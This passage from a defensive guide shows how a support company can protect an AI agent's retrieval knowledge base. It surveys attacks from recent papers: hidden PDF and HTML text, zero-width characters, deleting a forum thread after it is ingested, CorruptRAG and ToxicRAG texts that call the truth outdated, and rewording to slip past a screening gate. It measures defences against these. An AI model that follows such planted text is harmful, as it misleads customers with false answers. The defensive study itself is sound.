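If the author has changed "30 days" to "90 days" in the meantime, the hashes differ and the edit goes back to the staging area. *Proof-Gated Publication* includes a test in which a file changes after passing the check, and the system refuses to publish it. Calculating the second hash takes almost no computing time.

In the hash calculation, *t* has to be the extracted and cleaned text that the agent will read, together with its title, tags and any other field that accompanies it. ContextCrush used such a field. A hash of the uploaded PDF shows only that the file is the same, and a new version of the extractor may pull different text out of it. When the company updates its extractor and reprocesses old files, every text with a new hash needs another review, though software can limit it to the lines that changed.

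The system can also store a hash for each passage and check it whenever a search returns that passage. This would detect direct edits to the live index, which is how an insider defeated RAGShield. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies a similar rule to skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a task. An edited skill counts as new and must be verified before the next session, and a log records the hashes from before and after the edit.

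Links are harder, because the hash covers the address in the text and not the page at that address. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026), which deals with approvals for coding agents and software deployment, gives useful definitions. An approval is sound if it covers everything the task will draw on, including files that it reaches through references. It is exact if it also covers nothing else. A hash of one file is sound only if the task uses no other file. Otherwise the approval needs a manifest, which lists each item's location *p* with its hash:

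*m* = ((*p*₁, H(*t*₁)), …, (*p*ₖ, H(*t*ₖ)))

The reviewer then approves H(*m*), and a change to any listed item breaks the match. If the support agent can open the links in the card guide, the company copies the linked pages into the staging area and adds them to the manifest. If the agent only passes links on to customers, the company still has to recheck the addresses periodically, since a stranger can buy an expired domain. Approving a supplier's entire website as one unit would be sound but far from exact, because a new copyright year on one page would send the whole site back to the reviewer.

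### The page and the text behind it

The hash is of little use if the reviewer looked at something other than the text it covers. A PDF contains instructions for drawing the page and separate data for recovering its text, and the PDF standard doesn't require the two to agree. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, built 25 kinds of PDF in which the displayed text differs from the extracted text. In one, the font draws an R, but the lookup table that extractors use maps it to an A. Others contain text that the viewer never draws. Even when nothing is hidden, the text of a page in columns can be extracted in the wrong order.

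Liu and Ming tested 16 PDF programs, and each failed on some of these files, from 9 of the 25 for Adobe Acrobat to 22 for PDFium, an open-source PDF engine. All seven commercial AI services were vulnerable to at least 12. When Liu and Ming removed the tricks from the documents and repeated the questions 1,260 times, they got no false answers, so the tricks had caused the earlier ones.

Office files have the same problem. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, found 31 places in them where at least one of ten common extractors returned hidden text or dropped visible text. In a test manual, the maximum safe pressure is in the footer, and extractors that read only the main body leave it out. In a spreadsheet, Excel displays a total of $1,000 because of a number format, while most extractors return the stored value of 1,000,000. Li tried five such documents on four chat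 assistants and four coding agents. At least one document misled each product, and the attacks succeeded in 64 percent of 400 trials. A better model doesn't make up for poor extraction, since three different models that received the same faulty text all gave the wrong answer every time.

The review screen has to show the extracted text, which is what the reviewer approves, beside a picture of the page. The reviewer needs the extracted text to see the hidden text before approving it, and the picture to notice that the footer is missing.

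The company can't reject every file with hidden content, because Li found hidden text in 7 percent of ordinary Word documents and speaker notes in 71 percent of presentations. Instead, software has to compare the text a reader sees with the text the extractor returns. Li's program, Prism, works out the visible text from the file's formatting rules in about half a millisecond, and it flagged only 5 of 193 harmless files. When those rules don't determine the layout, as on most slides, Prism has to render the document, which takes about 12 seconds. Prism reproduced the visible text for all of Li's attacks, but Li designed both the attacks and the defence, and text in a tiny font got past some versions of the check.

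Liu and Ming's scanner checks PDFs for suspicious structures in less than 0.3 seconds per file on average. It raised a high-confidence font warning for 6.8 percent of academic papers. The 30 warnings they inspected by hand were all harmless, and most came from ordinary typesetting software. A flag from this scanner therefore justifies comparing the page with the text, but is not enough to reject a file.

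### Removing hidden elements and unusual characters

Web pages and forum posts also need cleaning, because their HTML can contain comments, text positioned off the screen, and labels meant only for screen readers. In its review of earlier work, *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes HTML comments that do not appear on the displayed page but reach the model in the raw text. A sanitiser deletes such elements, often by keeping only a short list of permitted tags.

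Cleaning often removes accessibility text too. If a help article shows a screenshot of the billing page, the alt text (a description for people who can't see the image) may contain the only written version of the steps. An agent that reads text needs that description as much as a blind customer does. The cleaner could instead turn it into visible text labelled as an image description, which the company then screens like everything else.

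Unicode normalisation works on single characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has several versions of many letters, as well as zero-width characters, which take up no space. A common form, NFKC, replaces variants with plain equivalents, and cleaning programs usually strip invisible characters at the same time. Both steps can damage harmless text. NFKC turns 10² into 102, and stripping zero-width characters can break normal spelling in Persian and several Indian scripts. NFKC also leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged, although it looks just like the Latin letter.

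In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested sanitising and normalisation on 6,200 social-media-style pages, with instructions planted in five kinds of places. Without any defence, models followed the planted instruction for 24.9 percent of questions on average. Sanitising reduced this to 13.1 percent, and normalisation alone to 21.3 percent. Combining both with a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage gave the lowest rate, 4.7 percent. If a sentence had no citation, the system generated it again. Cleaning reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points, and sanitising added 3.1 percent to the response time.

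Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, repeated the test. Guo and Wei had not released their pages, so the replication used new ones made from Reddit threads, with nine kinds of hiding places. For the 986 questions where the search returned the hostile page, sanitising and normalising together cut the attack success rate from 27.9 to 13.1 percent. The results differed greatly by hiding place:

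| Where the instruction was | Success without cleaning (%) | Success after cleaning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden element | 26 | 0 |
| Off-screen text | 32 | 0 |
| Alt text | 38 | 0 |
| Screen-reader label | 29 | 1 |
| Title of a vector image | 36 | 1 |
| Visible text | 43 | 40 |
| Look-alike letters | 20 | 17 |
| Code block | 25 | 26 |
| Text with zero-width characters inserted | 1 | 32 |

Cleaning nearly eliminated the attacks that a reader can't see but did almost nothing to stop instructions in plain view. It also made attacks that put zero-width characters in the instruction much more successful. They worked on 1 of 109 pages before cleaning and on 35 of 109 afterwards, because the invisible characters had garbled the instruction for the model and cleaning repaired it.

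Guo and Wei had found the opposite, that normalisation reduced zero-width attacks from 23.2 to 7.8 percent. Both results could be right if the attacks were built differently. Stripping invisible characters deletes a message written entirely in them, but it makes a message readable again if they were scattered between ordinary letters.

The company has to scan the raw text as well as the cleaned text. Zero-width characters in the middle of English words are a reason to hold a contribution whatever its content, but the cleaner removes them. The company should therefore keep the cleaner's list of removals with the contribution until it decides whether to accept it. The classifier that Ghadamyari and Habibi tested for automatic screening also caught more attacks when it was given the page's HTML instead of its plain text.

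Asking for citations didn't help in the replication, where the success rate with cleaning and citation prompts was 13.6 percent. Ghadamyari and Habibi requested citations but didn't check for them, which may explain part of the difference from Guo and Wei. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, was no safer, following 57.4 percent of the instructions without these defences and 21.7 percent with them. Both studies used fairly old open models, so the overall rates may be quite different for current ones. The near-zero results for hidden text should carry over better, because the cleaner deletes that text before any model reads it.

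### The format break

For files, AWS proposes a more drastic cleaning that it calls a format break. LibreOffice, an open-source office program, converts the file to PDF. Amazon Textract, an optical character recognition (OCR) service, renders each page as an image and reads the letters from it. A short program saves the letters as a plain text file, and only this file goes to the knowledge base.

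Text that doesn't show up in the image can't reach the agent. AWS gives the example of a guide to downloading a company's software, in which an attacker has added a second link in white text on a white background. An ordinary parser would copy the link without a person ever noticing it, but the format break removes it.

Liu and Ming also think reading the rendered page is the strongest defence against their PDFs, provided that the system does it every time. None of their 25 tricks worked on Gemini 3's web chat in files of 1, 40 and 80 pages, but 21 worked in a 120-page file, apparently because the service had switched to extracting text without notifying the user. The likely reason for such a switch is processing time, since rendering and OCR took more than 20 seconds per PDF in Liu and Ming's test. That would be manageable for the support company, because even 2,000 PDFs a week would need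 only around 11 hours of computing.

Lost content is the bigger problem. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten OCR systems, not including Textract, on 570 documents chosen for their difficulty. Tables came out far worse than running text. One system, Hunyuan-OCR, scored 86.1 out of 100 for text but only 52.5 for tables, though it had scored 91.8 for tables on an easier benchmark. After OCR, AWS's design saves everything as plain text, so even a table that Textract reads correctly may lose its rows and columns.

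OCR can also introduce false information into an accurate document. Sun and colleagues show a contract in which somebody had crossed out a 90-day deadline and written 60 days. The OCR kept every word but lost the line through the old number, so the text contained both deadlines, and the language model attributed the conflict to a drafting error. On documents where formatting carries meaning, OCR accuracy was about 83 percent, but only about 53 percent of the answers were right. A supplier's price list with the old prices crossed out would have the same problem.

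Code is also easily damaged, although the evidence comes from material that is harder to read than a cleanly rendered page. *psc2code* (2021), on recovering code from programming videos, reports missing brackets and misspelled names. *Handwritten Code Recognition for Pen-and-Paper CS Education* (2024) reports needing a separate step to restore indentation, which a language model could not always infer from the code. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong together, so a program with the wrong indentation can look almost right but behave differently.

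A format break removes alt text and link URLs. AWS lists six European languages in which Textract can read printed text, so the company would need another service for a Japanese manual.

Given these losses, the format break suits PDFs and Office files from unknown contributors, as long as they are mostly prose. For supplier manuals full of tables and commands, the company is better off extracting the text and comparing it with the rendered page. Converting a plain-text forum post to an image and back to text has little benefit. Neither the format break nor the comparison stops visible instructions or false statements.

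### When the source disappears

Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* describes a 2024 security audit of an open-source chatbot that resembles the support company's agent. Ask Astro answers technical questions about the Astronomer software using official documentation, as well as Stack Overflow threads and GitHub issues, which anyone can write.

The most serious finding in Trail of Bits' audit was an attack that depends mainly on timing. An attacker could use several fake accounts to post a complete discussion shortly before Ask Astro's scheduled ingestion run, let the run copy it, and then delete the thread before forum moderators had a chance to notice it. The chatbot would keep using the copy, because Ask Astro never checked whether a source still existed and had no way to delete bad documents. Trail of Bits doesn't report that anyone carried out the attack. It attributes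 the gap mainly to Ask Astro's role as a model for other developers rather than a production service.

The company could have prevented this by indexing a crawled page only if a second fetch, after a waiting period, returned text with the same hash, and by continuing to check afterwards that the source still existed. A thread that its author deletes right after the first fetch would never reach the index. An attacker could still get a thread indexed by leaving it up for the whole waiting period, but moderators and other users could see it during that time. The waiting period would also delay every legitimate page.

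The second part of the rule conflicts with treating deletions as contributions, because if the index copies every deletion, none of them is reviewed. Handling deletions by risk tier resolves the conflict. Only software has checked the ordinary entries, so when the source of one disappears, the publishing program hides the entry at once and a person looks at it later. At worst, the agent lacks an answer for a few days. A person has already read each high-consequence entry, so it can stay until a person decides whether to remove it, preferably the same day. If only a sentence disappears from a page that still exists, the old version stays in place until the new one passes review.

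Trail of Bits recommends passing all deletions and updates to the index promptly. The support company should instead send updates to the staging area, like any other edit. Trail of Bits also warns that synchronising with the source isn't enough, because forum moderators may have different aims from the people who run the chatbot.

Cleaning can also remove text that should have been kept. Ask Astro used search patterns to strip standard phrases from GitHub issues, and one pattern removed everything between the first appearance of one phrase and the last appearance of another. In a thread that contained the opening phrase, anyone could post a comment with the closing phrase and remove the comments in between from the indexed copy, though they remained visible on GitHub. A comment could also imitate the headings that Ask Astro put around each issue, so that the model received what looked like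 a separate thread by the vendor's own staff. The project has since fixed this.

Trail of Bits advises testing every parsing and cleaning step with simulated attacks as well as real data. The support company can also limit how much visible text the cleaner may remove before a person has to check the contribution. The review screen should take author names from a separate field that the text of a comment can't change.

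## Automatic screening and where to set its threshold

Cleaning removes hidden text, but visible commands and false statements remain. Each week 1,800 of the support company's contributions reach this point with nobody assigned to read them, so software has to pick out the ones that a person should review.

Most screening programs score each contribution and flag it if the score is above a threshold. At the support company, a flagged contribution stays in the staging area until someone has looked at it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless contributions that the program flags, and the miss rate is the share of hostile ones that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-positive rate, so one rate means little without the other. Research papers often give only one. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations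 of defences against RAG poisoning and found that 12 reported no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence used.

### Checks that read one document at a time

Pattern rules are the simplest check. They search for fixed phrases or structures, such as a sentence addressed to an AI system or a request to disregard other text. They take almost no computing power to run, and a reviewer can see why a rule fired. An attacker can usually get past them by rewording the text.

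Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and for a text of *T* tokens

PPL = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, but some attacks use strings of odd word fragments, which have high perplexity.

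Perplexity checks are weak because attackers now write their texts with language models, which produce very predictable prose. Researchers often describe a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a random hostile text gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.25 from the perplexity tests in *PoisonedRAG*, so the planted texts usually looked less suspicious than the genuine ones. Kumar and Sahaym scored texts with GPT-2, an old model, and got 0.77 for the same attack, but at the threshold they had set, the filter missed every planted text. *Confundo* (2026) describes a newer attack that also produces natural-looking text with low perplexity. A perplexity check is still useful for catching gibberish, but the company shouldn't count on it for anything else.

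Trained detectors learn from examples of hostile and harmless text. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing detectors on six document collections. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, caught nearly all texts with an explicit injected command. It also wrongly flagged 27.9 percent of harmless documents on average, ranging from 0.3 percent on a scientific collection to 57.5 percent on one drawn from Wikipedia. DataSentinel flagged only 0.4 percent of harmless documents but missed more than 97 percent of the texts generated by the PoisonedRAG attack, because those texts make false claims and contain no explicit command.

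The false-positive rates from 0.3 to 57.5 percent all came from a single detector. The support company therefore can't rely on a rate from a paper or a vendor, and has to measure its own by running the detector on contributions it has already received.

Finally, a large general-purpose model can act as a judge. It receives the text and a question, such as whether the text contains instructions meant for an AI, and returns a verdict. It can interpret text better than a small classifier, but is slower and more expensive.

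### A small gate and a large judge

Ghadamyari and Habibi compared several of these options on the forum-style pages they had used to test cleaning. Their main candidate was Kev-4B, a "decision model" that answers fixed questions about a text only with scores. They used its scores on two questions to decide whether to drop a passage: whether the text instructs an AI, and whether it is filler or designed to mislead. The other detectors below also ran on top of cleaning and citation prompts.

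| Detector added to cleaning | Attack success (%) | Harmless test pages wrongly flagged (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.6 | – |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 10.6 | 1.1 |
| Kev-4B, threshold 0.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Kev-4B, threshold 0.35 | 2.9 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge, threshold 0.5 | 0.4 | 18.3 |

Lowering Kev's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 halved the number of attacks that got through but multiplied the false positives by twelve. The large judge missed fewer attacks and produced fewer false positives than Kev did at 0.35. A company should therefore use the judge if it can tolerate false positives on roughly one in five harmless pages, and Kev at 0.5 otherwise. Other small decision models did much worse. Laya flagged 19.9 percent of the harmless pages and still let more attacks through than Kev, and Von was worse than random guessing at ranking hostile pages above harmless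 ones.

The judge cost about $0.15 per 1,000 passages and Kev about $0.015. That tenfold difference matters for a service that screens passages every time a customer asks a question, but the support company screens each contribution only once, on arrival. If each of the 1,800 contributions has ten passages, the weekly bill is about 27 cents for Kev and $2.70 for the judge, so the company can ignore the price difference and choose by the error rates.

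The judge has two other drawbacks. Between 95 and 99 percent of the scores from the strong judges were exactly 0 or 1, which leaves almost nothing to adjust with a threshold. A judge also has to read the hostile text, and the 70B model repeated the attacker's marker word in 146 of its 1,529 replies on attack pages. Repeating a word isn't the same as obeying an instruction, but the company should still run a judge without any tools and accept its answer only in a fixed format. If no valid score comes back, the contribution should stay in the staging area. (In the study such passages went through. That may suit a live service where a customer is waiting, but not a staging area.)

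The false-positive rates were measured on harmless pages that Ghadamyari and Habibi deliberately made difficult by including instructions for human readers. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary forum chat. A support company has less reason to expect lower rates, because most of the contributions it receives tell people to click, install or change something.

The 2.2 percent is also based on just 4 wrong flags among 186 pages. If the pages are treated as independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 5.4 percent, or roughly 10 to 100 false alarms a week at the support company. This range is probably too narrow, because all the difficult pages came from eight templates.

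The 5.7 percent is the share of questions for which the model followed the planted instruction. It is not a miss rate either, because some hostile pages got past the gate without affecting the model. This matters for a knowledge store because an entry that has no effect on the current model may work on one the company switches to later.

An attacker who could see the gate's scores gained little. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the instructions on 200 attack pages, up to eight times each, using the gate's score and the system's answer as feedback. Every page eventually scored below 0.35, but only 3.5 percent of the attacks worked, compared with 6.5 percent for the original instructions on those pages. To get past the gate, the text had to stop addressing the AI, and the AI then mostly ignored it. This is good news about injected commands, but the author of a false statement doesn't face the same trade-off,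 because a false statement doesn't need to address the AI.

### Filtering before the search

Where the filter runs can matter as much as how accurate it is. In a second experiment, Ghadamyari and Habibi took 200 questions, each with ten genuine passages, and added 20 machine-written clickbait passages per question. Without a filter, the search returned ten passages per question, and 92 percent of them were clickbait. The share of correct answers fell from 84 percent with only genuine passages to 28 percent.

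Filtering those ten results removed nearly all the fakes but left an average of 0.8 passages per question. With so few passages, only 23 percent of the model's answers were correct, which is worse than with no filter. When the gate instead screened the whole pool of 30 before the search chose its ten, 83 percent of the answers were correct. This required three gate calls for every passage the model received.

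Screening in the staging area gives the better order automatically, because the search covers only what has passed. The experiment was extreme. With one hostile contribution in 450, filtering the search results would usually leave plenty behind. But an attacker concentrates on one question, and the planted texts could easily make up most of the results for it.

Filtering at retrieval has one advantage over checking on arrival: the filter can compare each passage with the customer's actual question and flag any that copy it suspiciously closely. A check on arrival can only use predictions of what customers will ask. A company could run both and limit the retrieval filter to passages returned for sensitive questions.

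### Comparing documents with each other

A check that reads documents one at a time can't notice that five accounts have posted nearly the same advice. CleanBase, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, looks for such groups. To outnumber the genuine passages about a question, an attacker has to plant several texts, and texts written to support the same false answer tend to resemble each other. The method has three steps:

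1. The program links each document to the *k* documents whose embedding vectors are most similar to its own, ten by default, and records the cosine similarity for every link. The result is a nearest-neighbour graph.
2. The program draws a random half of the links and calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of their similarities. It then deletes every link whose similarity is not above τ = μ + *z*σ, with *z* set to 2.5.
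3. In what remains, the program searches for cliques, which are groups of at least three documents in which each is linked to all the others. It flags every document in a clique.

Suppose the mean similarity is 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.06. The cut-off is then

τ = 0.70 + 2.5 × 0.06 = 0.85

The program flags five planted guides to changing a payment card because each has a similarity of 0.93 to the others, which keeps all ten links between them. Two honest posts with a similarity of 0.90 also keep their link, but the program doesn't flag them because a pair doesn't count as a clique. It still flags nothing if a third post resembles only one of them.

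Without the cut-off, the program flagged more than 99 percent of harmless documents in the two collections where Jin and colleagues tried it, because every document has ten nearest neighbours, however distant. If the links' similarities follow a bell curve, only about 0.6 percent of them are more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

On HotpotQA, a collection of 5.2 million Wikipedia documents, removing the documents CleanBase flagged cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97 to 6 percent. CleanBase also flagged 4 percent of the harmless documents, more than 200,000. Across six collections, the average false-positive rate was 1.9 percent. The average miss rate was 5.7 percent for the basic version of PoisonedRAG and 34.2 percent for a version in which the attacker knows the search model and optimises each text separately. On one collection, changing the embedding model raised the miss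 rate from 9.6 to 92.6 percent.

Jin and colleagues delete whatever the program flags and argue that other documents usually contain the same information. On ordinary test questions, the search found a relevant document 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 66.0 percent before. On questions they wrote from documents that one of the tested detectors had wrongly flagged, the search found the source document 85.0 percent of the time, down from 93.8 percent. A customer forum has much less repetition than Wikipedia, and if the only post about a rare fault is deleted, no other post can replace it. The support company should therefore send flagged groups to a person instead of deleting them.

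The company should also expect different false alarms. For example, manuals for three versions of the same product are nearly identical and would form a clique every time. The company could treat a group from a single verified supplier as one item, so that a reviewer sees the group only once.

Attackers can adapt in two ways, each with a drawback. The first is to make their texts less alike. When an attacker asked a language model to reword them, CleanBase missed 20.3 percent on average. An attacker with full knowledge of the method got 96.1 percent past it. But texts that must differ from each other are harder to optimise for the search, and on the Natural Questions collection (real search queries answered from Wikipedia) this attack's success rate fell from 90 to 60 percent even with no defence in place.

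Jin and colleagues conclude from such losses that CleanBase is robust, which is a stronger claim than the results support. With CleanBase running, the fully informed attacker still succeeded in 57 percent of cases on that collection, so the method made the attack less effective but stopped hardly any of the adapted texts.

The other way is to plant fewer texts. Two documents can never form a clique, so CleanBase has no effect on an attacker who submits only two. On a collection of financial questions, going from five texts to two reduced the basic attack's success rate from 42 to 29 percent, a drop many attackers would accept.

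An attacker can also spread submissions to the support company over time, for example by sending one guide a week for five weeks. The program therefore has to compare each new contribution with the live entries as well as with the others in the staging area. When a new text completes a clique, someone has to review the entries already in it again.

### One text that calls the truth outdated

CorruptRAG, the single-document attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, avoids both kinds of check because its text contains no command and a single document doesn't form a group. The text presents the true answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as confirmed by newer information, which exploits language models' tendency to favor whatever seems most recent.

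CorruptRAG succeeded in 97 percent of cases with GPT-4o-mini and the Natural Questions collection, compared with 69 percent for a single PoisonedRAG text. A language model used as a detector caught 95 percent of explicit injected commands and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless texts. Against CorruptRAG, it caught 10 percent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the harmless ones, so a flagged text was less likely to be hostile than an unflagged one.

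Rewording with a language model barely helped, and the attack still succeeded 91 percent of the time. Giving the model more correct material reduced the success rate to 80 percent, although it cut PoisonedRAG's from 69 to 14 percent. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also found that attacks generally worked less often as researchers added relevant text to the store. A company should therefore worry most about subjects with only one or two entries.

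*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version of the same idea, in which a program writes a short story about how knowledge changed. In one example, the text says that film records used to credit Greg Wise as Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. It then reports that mislabelled casting archives were discovered, and names several institutions, some real and some only real-sounding, that now credit Hugh Grant. The model repeated the claim that Grant played the role.

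ToxicRAG planted one text per question and succeeded in 86 to 91 percent of cases on Natural Questions, 74 to 80 percent on HotpotQA and 61 to 63 percent on MS-MARCO, a collection of web search questions. It matched or beat the other single-document attacks in every combination of collection and model. These rates probably overstate the attack's effectiveness. The tests used small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the first two collections were cut from millions of genuine passages to only 100 to 200, which left the planted texts with little competition.

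Lu and colleagues left testing against defences to future work, so we don't know how often screening would miss ToxicRAG's texts. CleanBase's design prevents it from flagging a lone text. A perplexity filter is unlikely to catch much fluent prose written by a language model, and a detector for injected commands won't flag these texts because they contain no commands.

Software could instead look for contradictions with existing entries, but deciding automatically which side is right is risky. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt one published method that looks for contradictions among the retrieved passages and keeps the largest group that agrees. Across their test collections, it missed 79 to 100 percent of the planted passages and removed 19 to 53 percent of the harmless ones. One likely reason is that five planted texts agree perfectly, while genuine texts differ in small ways.

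A contradiction is more useful as a reason to ask a reviewer. If a contribution claims that a live entry is out of date, the company can hold it and show the reviewer both texts, along with the sources it cites. But every honest correction also contradicts an entry. A customer who writes that the billing menu moved in last month's release may well be right. Because this rule would delay the contributions that keep the knowledge base current, it makes sense mainly for entries where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

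### Layers with the same weakness

TriShieldRAG stacks imperfect checks at three stages in the hope that each catches what the others miss. A filter examises each document's wording and statistics on arrival, a second program re-ranks search results by their estimated trustworthiness, and three language models from different vendors then have to agree on the answer. Mohanty and colleagues tested it with PoisonedRAG's original texts in a store of 2.68 million passages and measured a fall in attack success from 79 to 1 percent.

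They then changed only the formatting of the planted texts, leaving the false claims intact. The arrival filter's score fell from 0.5 to zero for all 500 texts they tested, and the filter let every one through. The other two layers then added no protection. With all three layers running, attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time on Natural Questions and 85 percent on HotpotQA, compared with 56 and 86 percent for the system with no defences.

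The later layers failed together because both rely on the same retrieved passages. Three models that read the same poisoned text tend to give the same wrong answer, and their agreement reached 0.96 in conditions where almost 99 percent of attacks succeeded. Using models from different vendors made little difference. Mohanty and colleagues think it is sounder to have a model answer from each passage separately before comparing the answers.

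Mohanty and colleagues had also expected the later layers to work as long as planted texts made up less than half of the retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, the limit was 21 percent. A single planted text makes up 20 percent of the results when a search returns five passages, and 13 percent of attacks succeeded at that level. The researchers haven't tested CorruptRAG against their system, but it would probably succeed more than 13 percent of the time, since its text is written to work even when it is outnumbered.

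The arrival filter's sudden failure fits a wider problem that Kumar and Sahaym describe. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted text, and at least 8 of the 21 evaluations they surveyed used texts built this way. When they deleted only the question from the original texts, the search still returned 93 percent of them, but the miss rate of RAGuard, a published filter, rose from 19 to 76 percent. Detection rates in this literature may therefore partly measure how well a filter spots a copied question. Real attackers can leave the question out, and legitimate help articles often have one in the title.

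Their study is small, with 40 test questions per collection, and they used their own versions of most defences. But Mohanty and colleagues independently found much the same thing, because their formatting change also removed the copied question.

For the support company, adding a check is worthwhile only if it examines something the existing checks don't. Kev finds commands and CleanBase finds groups, so they complement each other reasonably well. With false positive rates of 2.2 and 1.9 percent, the pair flags about 4 percent of harmless contributions if their false positives are independent. Neither helps with a lone falsehood that sounds plausible, and a third detector trained on injected commands wouldn't either.

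### How many flags a threshold produces

The company can calculate its weekly number of flags from the number of contributions *N*, the number of hostile contributions *h*, the share *c* of hostile contributions that the check catches, and the check's false-positive rate *f*.

flags = *hc* + (*N* − *h*)*f*

Assume first a check that catches 90 percent of hostile contributions and flags 2 percent of harmless ones. With 4 hostile contributions among 1,800, it raises

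4 × 0.90 + 1,796 × 0.02 = 3.6 + 35.9 ≈ 40

flags a week. Only one flag in eleven is right, though both rates sound excellent, because harmless contributions are so much more common. A lower threshold might catch 98 percent and flag 20 percent. That gives about 363 flags, of which 3.9 are hostile, or roughly one in 93.

The second setting finds 0.32 more hostile contributions a week but also produces 324 more flags, so reviewers read about 1,000 extra flags for each additional hostile contribution found. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm a poisoned entry does and how many people the company has to read flags.

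Under the risk tiers, the low threshold applies only to unknown contributors, which saves much of that reading. Suppose unknown accounts submit 300 of the 1,800 contributions and 3 of the 4 hostile ones.

| Setting | Flags a week | Hostile among them | Hostile entries admitted a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High threshold for everyone | 40 | 3.6 | 21 |
| Low threshold for everyone | 363 | 3.9 | 4 |
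| Low threshold for unknown accounts only | 93 | 3.8 | 8 |

The mixed setting provides most of the benefit with about a quarter of the flags. It relies on the guess that most attackers use new accounts, and it works less well if they start buying or stealing old ones.

The costs can also determine the threshold directly. Kumar and Sahaym apply a long-established rule from decision theory. If a miss costs ρ times as much as a false alarm, the company should flag a contribution whenever its probability *p* of being hostile satisfies

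*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

If letting in a poisoned entry is as bad as 50 unnecessary readings, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. A threshold this low is reasonable because attacks are rare.

The rule works only if *p* is a real probability, and a detector's score usually isn't. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of hostile and harmless texts and gives a contribution a score of 0.9. In its training data that meant odds of 9 to 1. The odds before reading anything at the support company are 4 to 1,796, so the corrected odds are

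9 × 4/1,796 ≈ 0.02

The contribution has about a 2 percent chance of being hostile, which is barely enough to flag it under the rule. A company that mistook the 0.9 for a 90 percent chance and set its threshold at 0.02 would flag almost everything.

Adjusting the threshold this way makes little difference for detectors that give nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1. When Kumar and Sahaym tried the rule on their own detector, it changed no decisions in 12 of 26 test conditions.

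This arithmetic depends on rates the company has measured itself. The false-positive rate is fairly easy to measure. Staff read several hundred past contributions, set aside anything suspicious, and run the check on the rest. With 500 harmless contributions and a true rate of 2 percent, they would expect about 10 false flags, which is enough to distinguish 2 percent from 20.

The miss rate is harder because so few real attacks arrive. The company has to write its own hostile contributions, put them through the staging area, and make sure that none reaches the live index. It should count injected commands and false statements separately, since an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. If two of the four weekly attacks were explicit commands and two were texts like CorruptRAG's, the detector that caught 95 percent of the former and 10 percent of the latter would find

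2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.10 = 2.1

of the four, or about half. The 90 percent in the running example is therefore optimistic for any company whose attackers have read the recent papers.

Thresholds also go out of date. Kumar and Sahaym padded planted medical texts with shuffled words until they were as long as genuine ones. Their detector still ranked most of the padded texts as more suspicious than harmless texts (AUROC 0.953), but the scores had shifted, and at the old threshold it missed 98.6 percent of the padded texts. A new threshold, set to flag 5 percent of harmless texts, cut the miss rate to 32.1 percent. The support company should rerun its test set whenever it changes the extractor, cleaner or detector, and add to the set every hostile contribution its reviewers find.

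## What human reviewers should check and what they miss

The reviewers at the support company read the 200 high-consequence contributions and everything the screening software flags. The hard cases are fluent false statements, which software handles badly. A person can find out whether a claim is true, whether the contributor is in a position to make it, and whether the change makes sense. For example, a customer may well be right about a workaround but has no authority to announce a new bank account for refunds.

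AWS considers it unfeasible to check every document by hand at scale, and expects human monitoring to catch only the less sophisticated, visible attacks. That expectation is fair for reviewers who only read the documents, but reviewers who also look things up can catch more.

### One supplier update, step by step

Suppose Tarnpay, an invented payment supplier, sends a new version of its integration guide, a PDF the agent uses when customers ask how to connect their shops to the billing system. The file comes from Tarnpay's usual account with a valid signature. It lists the package `tarnpay` as deprecated, meaning the supplier advises against using it and plans to drop it, and tells customers to install `tarnpay-connect` by the end of the month. The screening software finds nothing wrong, but the guide contains an install command, so a person has to review it.

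| Check | What the reviewer does | What she finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden text | Views the extracted text beside the rendered page | The two match |
| Changes | Compares the text with the last version a person approved | A deprecation notice, a new package, a new support address, and a missing sentence that told customers to keep payment verification switched on |
| Packages and commands | Looks up the package in the public registry and runs the commands on an isolated machine | The commands work, but an account with no other packages published this one nine days ago |
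| Links and contacts | Compares them with the contract and with Tarnpay's website, which she opens from her own bookmark | The support address uses Tarnpay's domain but isn't on its contact page |
| "Deprecated" | Looks for the same notice in the old package's registry entry and release notes | No notice, and a new release last month |
| Authority | Calls the number in the contract and asks who decided on the change | An engineer confirms only part of it |

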